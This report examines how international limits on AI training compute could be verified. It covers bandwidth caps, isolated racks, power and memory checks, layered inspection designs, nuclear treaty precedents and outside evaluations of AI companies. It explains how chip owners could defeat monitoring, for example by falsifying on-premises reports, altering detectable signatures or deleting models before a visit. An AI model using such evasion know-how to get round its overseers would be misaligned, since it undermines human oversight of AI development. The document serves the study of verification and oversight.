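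By a rough estimate, training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, would need around 100 GB a second for each copy of the model, while a group of 72 chips running it would need about 1.4 MB a second. The gap is so wide that the limit need not be precise, although a busy image service might need a higher one. Loading a model onto the chips also briefly exceeds the limit, so the rule has to allow for it.

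In the trial, the idea worked on four chips with small models and a cooperative owner. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install such software in a few person-weeks. But the software runs on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily falsify its reports. The researchers call it unfit for real use in its present form. Amodo Design has put a limiter on separate network processors, which is a step towards equipment that the owner doesn't control.

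The limit is aimed at pretraining. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether it would stop reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference with a smaller amount of training in between. A limit also can't show which model the chips are running.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a stricter arrangement, in which each group of chips gets just enough equipment to serve models up to a fixed size. The example is a rack for a model as large as Anthropic's Fable, which Lucid estimates has 6 trillion weights. The rack has 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, 30.5 TB of fast memory (including 13.5 TB of the fastest kind) and 4 TB of fast storage, and its connection to the outside is restricted.

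At one byte per weight, the model would fill less than half of the fastest memory. Training it by the usual method would take about 16 bytes per weight, or 96 TB, nearly three times the rack's total memory and storage. The owner could still train a smaller model inside the rack, but at 40 percent utilisation the 72 chips would do only about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Isolating a rack could therefore enforce the European or American threshold fairly well, even if nobody knew what the rack was computing, but it could not enforce a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

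### Power, heat and memory

Training and inference also differ in how they use power and memory, so inspectors might recognise them from measurements. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li used the model Claude to judge, from records of power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, whether chips were training or running a model and how large the model was. But an owner who knows which signs the inspectors use can try to change them, and nobody yet knows how well such classifiers would then work.

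Power readings may be more useful for checking that the owner has declared all the work. Suppose 1,000 chips are available for a day, or 24,000 chip-hours. Inspectors rerun samples of the declared jobs and work out that those jobs needed 18,000 chip-hours. If they estimate from the power readings that the chips were busy for 23,000, the other 5,000 need an explanation. To do this reliably, inspectors would need a good model of how much power each kind of work should take. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, lists this as an unsolved problem.

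Inspectors could also have the owner clear a machine's memory, to make sure it holds no undeclared model or data. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes a test that Amodo Design is developing to check that the memory has been cleared. The inspectors send a short random number, from which the machine calculates enough further numbers to fill its memory. They then ask for the contents of random locations and allow about a millisecond for each answer. A machine that had kept something else in a location would have to recalculate the missing number. That takes at least 65,536 steps, and the processor in the test could do only about 41,000 in a millisecond.

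Amodo first wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 MB of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. It then measured how fast the method runs on Nvidia H200 chips. From these results it estimates that wiping one server tray of GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the disks are included, since they slow down sharply as they fill. If done once a month, the shorter wipe would take 0.1 percent of the tray's time and the longer one over 3 percent. All the machines that can exchange data have to be wiped at the same time, since otherwise the owner could move the data between them. A small part of the memory, which Amodo hopes to keep below 1 GB, has to hold the wiping program.

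### Three designs for a complete system

No single method covers every kind of violation, so several groups have worked out how to combine methods. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which should eventually be able to detect violations by itself.

| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips' own signed records of what they ran | A rival may not trust the manufacturer, and owners may have to replace older chips. |
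| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment beside the chips. |
| Power meters and other sensors | Signs of activity, compared with recomputed samples | Analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust. |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are. |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | People may lie successfully. |
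| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings. |

If the six layers each had a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, at least one would detect it 98 percent of the time. In practice, they are less independent than that, because taps and sensors both rely on trusted computers to analyse the data, and a government that frightens its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation.

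*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines what verification would be possible under unfavourable conditions. It assumes that developers can spread training over many data centres with little loss, that methods improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty must cover that work too. The assumption that methods improve quickly already looks realistic, given how many of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

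Under these conditions, they conclude that rules for computation in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. One scheme would put specialised monitoring devices in the data centres and send samples to a separate data centre that both sides had checked. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years.

A data centre that both sides trust may be hard to build, because whoever supplies its chips could tamper with them. Researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to make electronics that both sides could accept, but have succeeded only with very simple devices. Cankaya therefore advises against waiting for trusted AI chips and proposes letting each side use its own.

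In this system, the owner, the inspectors and a third party each install a small computer in a guarded room in the owner's data centre. Each computer receives the same sample of recorded traffic, recomputes it and produces a verdict. A verdict leaves the room only if all three match, and the owner sees everything that goes out. All three parties need to trust only a few simple parts in common, such as the glass splitters that copy the light in a fibre, which they can examine under a microscope.

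The computers need fast AI chips to repeat the work, and those chips might have been tampered with. Each side would therefore use its own simple device to send the fast chip the inputs without the declared answer, and then to compare the chip's result with that answer. A tampered-with chip could not simply return the declared answer, because it would not have received it.

As in a count of chips, if 3,000 random checks all succeed, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of the declarations are false, however many chips the owner has. But for an owner with a million H100s, 0.1 percent of the work could equal a year's work by 1,000 chips, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold. Large owners may therefore need many more checks if the limit is a fixed number of operations.

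Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. Nobody has yet built such a system, and the secure room, the protection against hidden channels and the procedure for disputes are unresolved. One reply in the LessWrong discussion *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until the methods for verifying training are ready.

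The three designs share many features, including taps, recomputation and small secure computers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the field is small. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND and Oxford papers, and Baker commented on Cankaya's draft. More people are now involved. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on such methods in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Even so, five years is a long time given the pace of AI development. At the rate METR measured this year, OpenAI's pretraining loss would reach Pachocki's range of unknown abilities within months.

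### Switching the chips off

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires owners to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors can confirm that a site is idle much more easily than they can determine what a working site is computing, because idle chips use almost no electricity.

At a working site with 10,000 H100s, inspectors could not detect 100 extra chips with a power meter. But if the same site were shut down and drew only 50 kW for lights, alarms and cameras, switching on 100 chips would triple its demand. Inspectors would need meters on every power line and a check for generators and batteries. They would not need access to software, and they would learn no trade secrets.

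Inspectors would also have to make sure the chips stayed where they were. Engineers could disconnect the power and network cables and seal the connections, and inspectors could return without warning to check serial numbers. For more assurance, the owner could move the servers to guarded storage, so that restarting them would take weeks. New START's gravel-filled silos worked on the same principle because the owner could restore them only through slow, visible work.

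A shutdown is expensive. Ten thousand H100s cost about $400 million and lose value while idle, and their customers lose service. The parties could limit these losses by letting owners restart chips as soon as inspectors could monitor them, perhaps starting with isolated racks for inference. Owners would then have a good reason to help develop monitoring methods. The shutdown would not affect undeclared chips, so they would make up a larger share of the world's working capacity.

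Inspectors would also have to notice a restart quickly, since 10,000 H100s can reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Inspectors who visited every six months could miss a complete training run above that threshold, while a meter that reported every hour would give the other side almost the full 29 days to respond.

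## How much certainty is enough, and what does inspection give away?

Random stock checks, power readings and recomputed samples all leave some chance that a violation goes unnoticed. More inspection reduces that chance but never to zero, so governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. Disagreement over this helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963.

### Three inspections or seven

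Seismographs at the time could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union offered three, according to a chronology in TIME. The Soviets withdrew their offer in 1961, saying the West wanted only to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven a year, and the Soviets were again willing to discuss two or three.

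Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. No technical expert had worked out either one, as Daley points out in an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed. The Americans worried about small underground tests, below five kilotons, but The Harvard Crimson argued in March 1963 that better seismology had already made the demand for seven inspections look unwarranted.

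In April the Americans and British reportedly proposed about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). On 15 July Khrushchev told the Western negotiators that he would permit no inspections, according to the US State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The treaty signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where inspectors were not needed, but did not ban underground tests.

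The value of three or seven inspections depended on how many unexplained tremors seismologists could rule out. As a rough calculation, suppose seismographs recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have had a 6 percent chance of reaching the right place, and seven would have had a 14 percent chance. If seismologists could have narrowed the list to ten tremors, three inspections would have had a 30 percent chance, so better seismology would have helped more than four extra inspections.

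### What inspectors learn by accident

Daley applies this history to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. To check that a run stayed within its declared size, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The inspectors would also learn from the answers how fast the other country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

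The host can withhold information, but that leaves the inspectors with more doubt, which opponents of the agreement at home can use to demand more access. Better analysis does not remove the difficulty, because software that is good at spotting a forbidden training run is also good at extracting secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of reports on chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when compared with satellite images and job advertisements. The host also has to consider what a rival might work out from the same records in ten years.

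Daley therefore wants monitoring to have what he calls "filterability". Inspectors should receive the evidence of compliance separately from everything else, and the host should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. He thinks no one has shown that this is possible against a determined state.

### When the answer is only yes or no

Some inspections have already come close to verifying compliance without exposing secrets. The covers on New START's reentry vehicles let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design. In Shavit's scheme for checking training runs, a computer reads the weights and data but reports only whether the model complied. Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics to achieve something similar. In such cases, inspectors can gain more assurance without learning more secrets. Checking twice as many runs would make cheating riskier but still show inspectors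 only whether each run complied.

However, a series of answers can reveal a run's size. Suppose inspectors knew that a run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and could choose a new limit each time they asked whether it exceeded the limit. Each answer would let them halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, and after ten answers they would know the run's size to within 1 percent. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

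A "no" from a check causes more trouble than a "yes" because it may mean that the owner cheated, a chip failed or somebody lost a file, and inspectors cannot tell which without seeing more. The host then faces the choice Daley describes while the other side already suspects it of cheating. A dispute procedure could reveal evidence in stages, for example by repeating the check on other hardware before anyone looks at the logs.

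Yes-or-no methods also need a specific thing to test, such as a declared run or a declared chip. Inspectors searching a suspicious building for undeclared chips have to look around, and they will see whatever else is there. Daley's argument is therefore strongest for searches and disputes, and weaker for routine checks of declared work.

### Adding up imperfect checks

Parties that cannot get one reliable check may combine several weak ones. Suppose a power meter, a network tap and a whistleblower programme each catch 50 percent of violations. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss a violation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, so together they catch 87.5 percent.

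The result is much worse if the checks share a weakness. For example, three technical checks might send their data to the same computer for analysis, and a violator might have a 40 percent chance of corrupting it. If the violator succeeds, all three checks fail; otherwise, each catches five violations in six. Each check still catches 50 percent overall (0.6 × 5/6), and testing any one of them would show nothing unusual, but together they catch only about 60 percent.

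| How the three checks fail | Violations caught by each | Violations caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 50% | 87.5% |
| All together in 40% of cases, otherwise independently | 50% | 60% |
| Always together | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, two of the three checks add nothing. RAND's six layers of verification combine technical evidence with human sources partly for this reason. If a state tampers with a computer, an engineer could still reveal it.

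### What an alarm means

Each check can also flag a compliant site by mistake. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, of which ten are breaking the rules. Each of the three checks catches 50 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of compliant sites, and their errors are independent. The inspectors have to decide how many checks must flag a site before raising an alarm.

| Checks that must agree | Violators flagged, on average | Honest sites flagged, on average | Share of alarms that are real |
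|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 8.75 of 10 | 58 of 990 | 13% |
| Any two | 5 of 10 | 1.2 of 990 | 81% |
| All three | 1.25 of 10 | Fewer than 0.01 of 990 | More than 99% |

With the most sensitive rule, seven in eight alarms are false, even though each check correctly clears about 98 percent of honest sites. If only one of the 1,000 sites were breaking the rules, 1.5 percent of alarms would be real. Cheating is probably rare under a treaty that works, so most of the alarms will be false.

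Inspectors can still use a sensitive rule if a single alarm leads only to a minor step, such as a written question or a second sample. They would save intrusive visits for sites where two different checks both raise an alarm.

### How much warning is enough

Finding a violation is useful only if the other parties have time to determine whether it is real and respond before the violator gains an important advantage.

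Whether inspections are quick enough depends on the compute limit they enforce. Suppose inspectors take up to 30 days to notice an undeclared training run, another 30 to establish what happened and 60 to agree on a response. The violator then has up to 120 days, in which 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would do about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 290 days on those chips, so the response would come well before it ended. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have ended three months before the response.

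The time available also depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress doubles in speed, a violation that goes unnoticed for six months gives the violator as much progress as a year used to. Daley adds that two states have good reason to exchange warnings if both expect to be overtaken sooner or later, but a state that expects its temporary lead to become permanent would give away its main advantage by doing so.

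Notice before a visit also gives the owner time to move or delete models, though moving chips takes much longer. If copying a trillion-weight model takes 13 minutes, an owner with 24 hours' warning could send more than 100 such models elsewhere. Deleting files is even quicker, because erasing the key to an encrypted disk makes everything on it unreadable within seconds. But 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, and a crew removing 100 servers a day would need almost two weeks and many lorries to clear them.

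A visit at a day's notice can therefore work for chips but is a poor way to look for software. For software, inspectors need records made before the owner learns which period they will check. For example, if network taps have been sending out hashes of the traffic, an owner who deletes the traffic will fail the check.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Baker studied nuclear verification and concluded in 2023 that problems like these need not make AI treaties impossible. The strongest inspection system for each kind of nuclear agreement had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating and had detected them all.

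This is encouraging, but the number of attempts is small. If there were three attempts and inspectors caught all three, their chance of catching any one attempt could still be as low as 37 percent, since at that rate they would catch all three about 5 percent of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). There could also be attempts that nobody knows about because they succeeded and stayed secret.

Baker considered rules on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips, with compliance checked through mechanisms built into the chips. He expected three main objections: inspections would expose secrets, cost too much, and have no basis in law or precedent. He thought nuclear negotiators had overcome objections at least as serious. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the superpowers even disclosed their missile bases. By his rough estimate, inspecting AI data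 centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less.

His conclusion depended on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop affordable, tamper-resistant ways to check chips without revealing the owner's secrets. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Nuclear inspections also expanded from a limited start. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country, and the superpowers admitted inspectors to intermediate-range missile sites before long-range ones.

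By December 2026 researchers had made some progress on the first preparation, with prototypes of network taps, traffic limits and proofs. Governments had hardly begun the second. Baker's assumption that dangerous training needs an industrial number of chips looks weaker now that Anthropic has trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He warned that states might accept less intrusive inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority.

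### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic's research, conducted by invitation between mid-August and late October 2026, is the closest thing so far to an inspection of a leading AI developer. According to Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

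METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a shorter visit could have led to another conclusion. METR also examined a private version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

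Anthropic heavily cut METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose the cuts and identify which conclusions depended on the missing material.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would help others go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. This is an example of Daley's dilemma, in which the evidence that would convince an outsider is also what a competitor would most like to have.

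Anthropic has since gone further in a separate arrangement announced in October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less access, and some need the company's approval to publish.

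On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. Under one condition quoted in Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined.

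Under the New START arms treaty, the visiting inspectors picked the missile to inspect, whereas the AI companies choose both the reviewers and what they may see. The companies have also discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, and barring an evaluator placed at one company from working at a rival at the same time (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Both measures would protect secrets, but an engineer might speak less freely to an evaluator with a colleague in the room.

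### A delay that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next large model to January 2027. Outsiders would probably struggle to confirm this. A data centre that looks busy from outside could be serving customers, running experiments or doing reinforcement learning, and the announcement rules out none of these. Even someone who knew the chips were training a model would have to decide whether further pretraining of an existing model, or a series of smaller trial runs, broke the promise.

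An evaluator inside the company could check much more. A large pretraining run occupies many chips for months and would be hard to keep out of the company's job records. The evaluator could find it without seeing customer data or the model's architecture, but would need a complete list of the company's computing sites, including rented ones, and a definition of what the company had promised not to start. The public or a rival government would then have to trust the evaluator.

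Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" such commitments is premature. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, notes that companies do not usually make standardised claims about risk that somebody could clearly confirm or refute. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety, but an auditor could not tell how much they had slowed down without a figure for the normal speed.

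### What governments have agreed

In the United States, the main new commitment is the White House Accord, which leading AI companies signed in autumn 2026. Under the accord, whose text Thezvi reproduces, each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports. The signatories include the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, as well as Elon Musk and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

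The accord is voluntary. Asked whether it was binding, President Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding, yeah." It provides for outside auditors to assess whether a company's own controls work, but they don't check compliance with a common limit because the accord sets none. Companies don't have to publish the audits or send them to the government. The accord leaves open whether Congress should later turn these steps into law.

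Governments have less in place with each other. China and the United States agreed during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that each side would be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

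Neither government has announced any declarations, inspections or shared measurements as part of this. Each would decide for itself whether to report an incident it learned of in its own laboratories, and the other would have no agreed way to discover an unreported one. Common testing methods could be useful later, since two states that measure models the same way would find it easier to agree on a limit.

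Trump showed little interest in going further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the summit, putting the American lead at a year or more (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Daley expects the leader to behave this way if it thinks its lead will last.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Mittelsteadt's method of tracing every command that can reach a weapon might check part of the agreement, but only if each country opened its weapon-release systems to the other.

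The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Neither side appears to have published a result.
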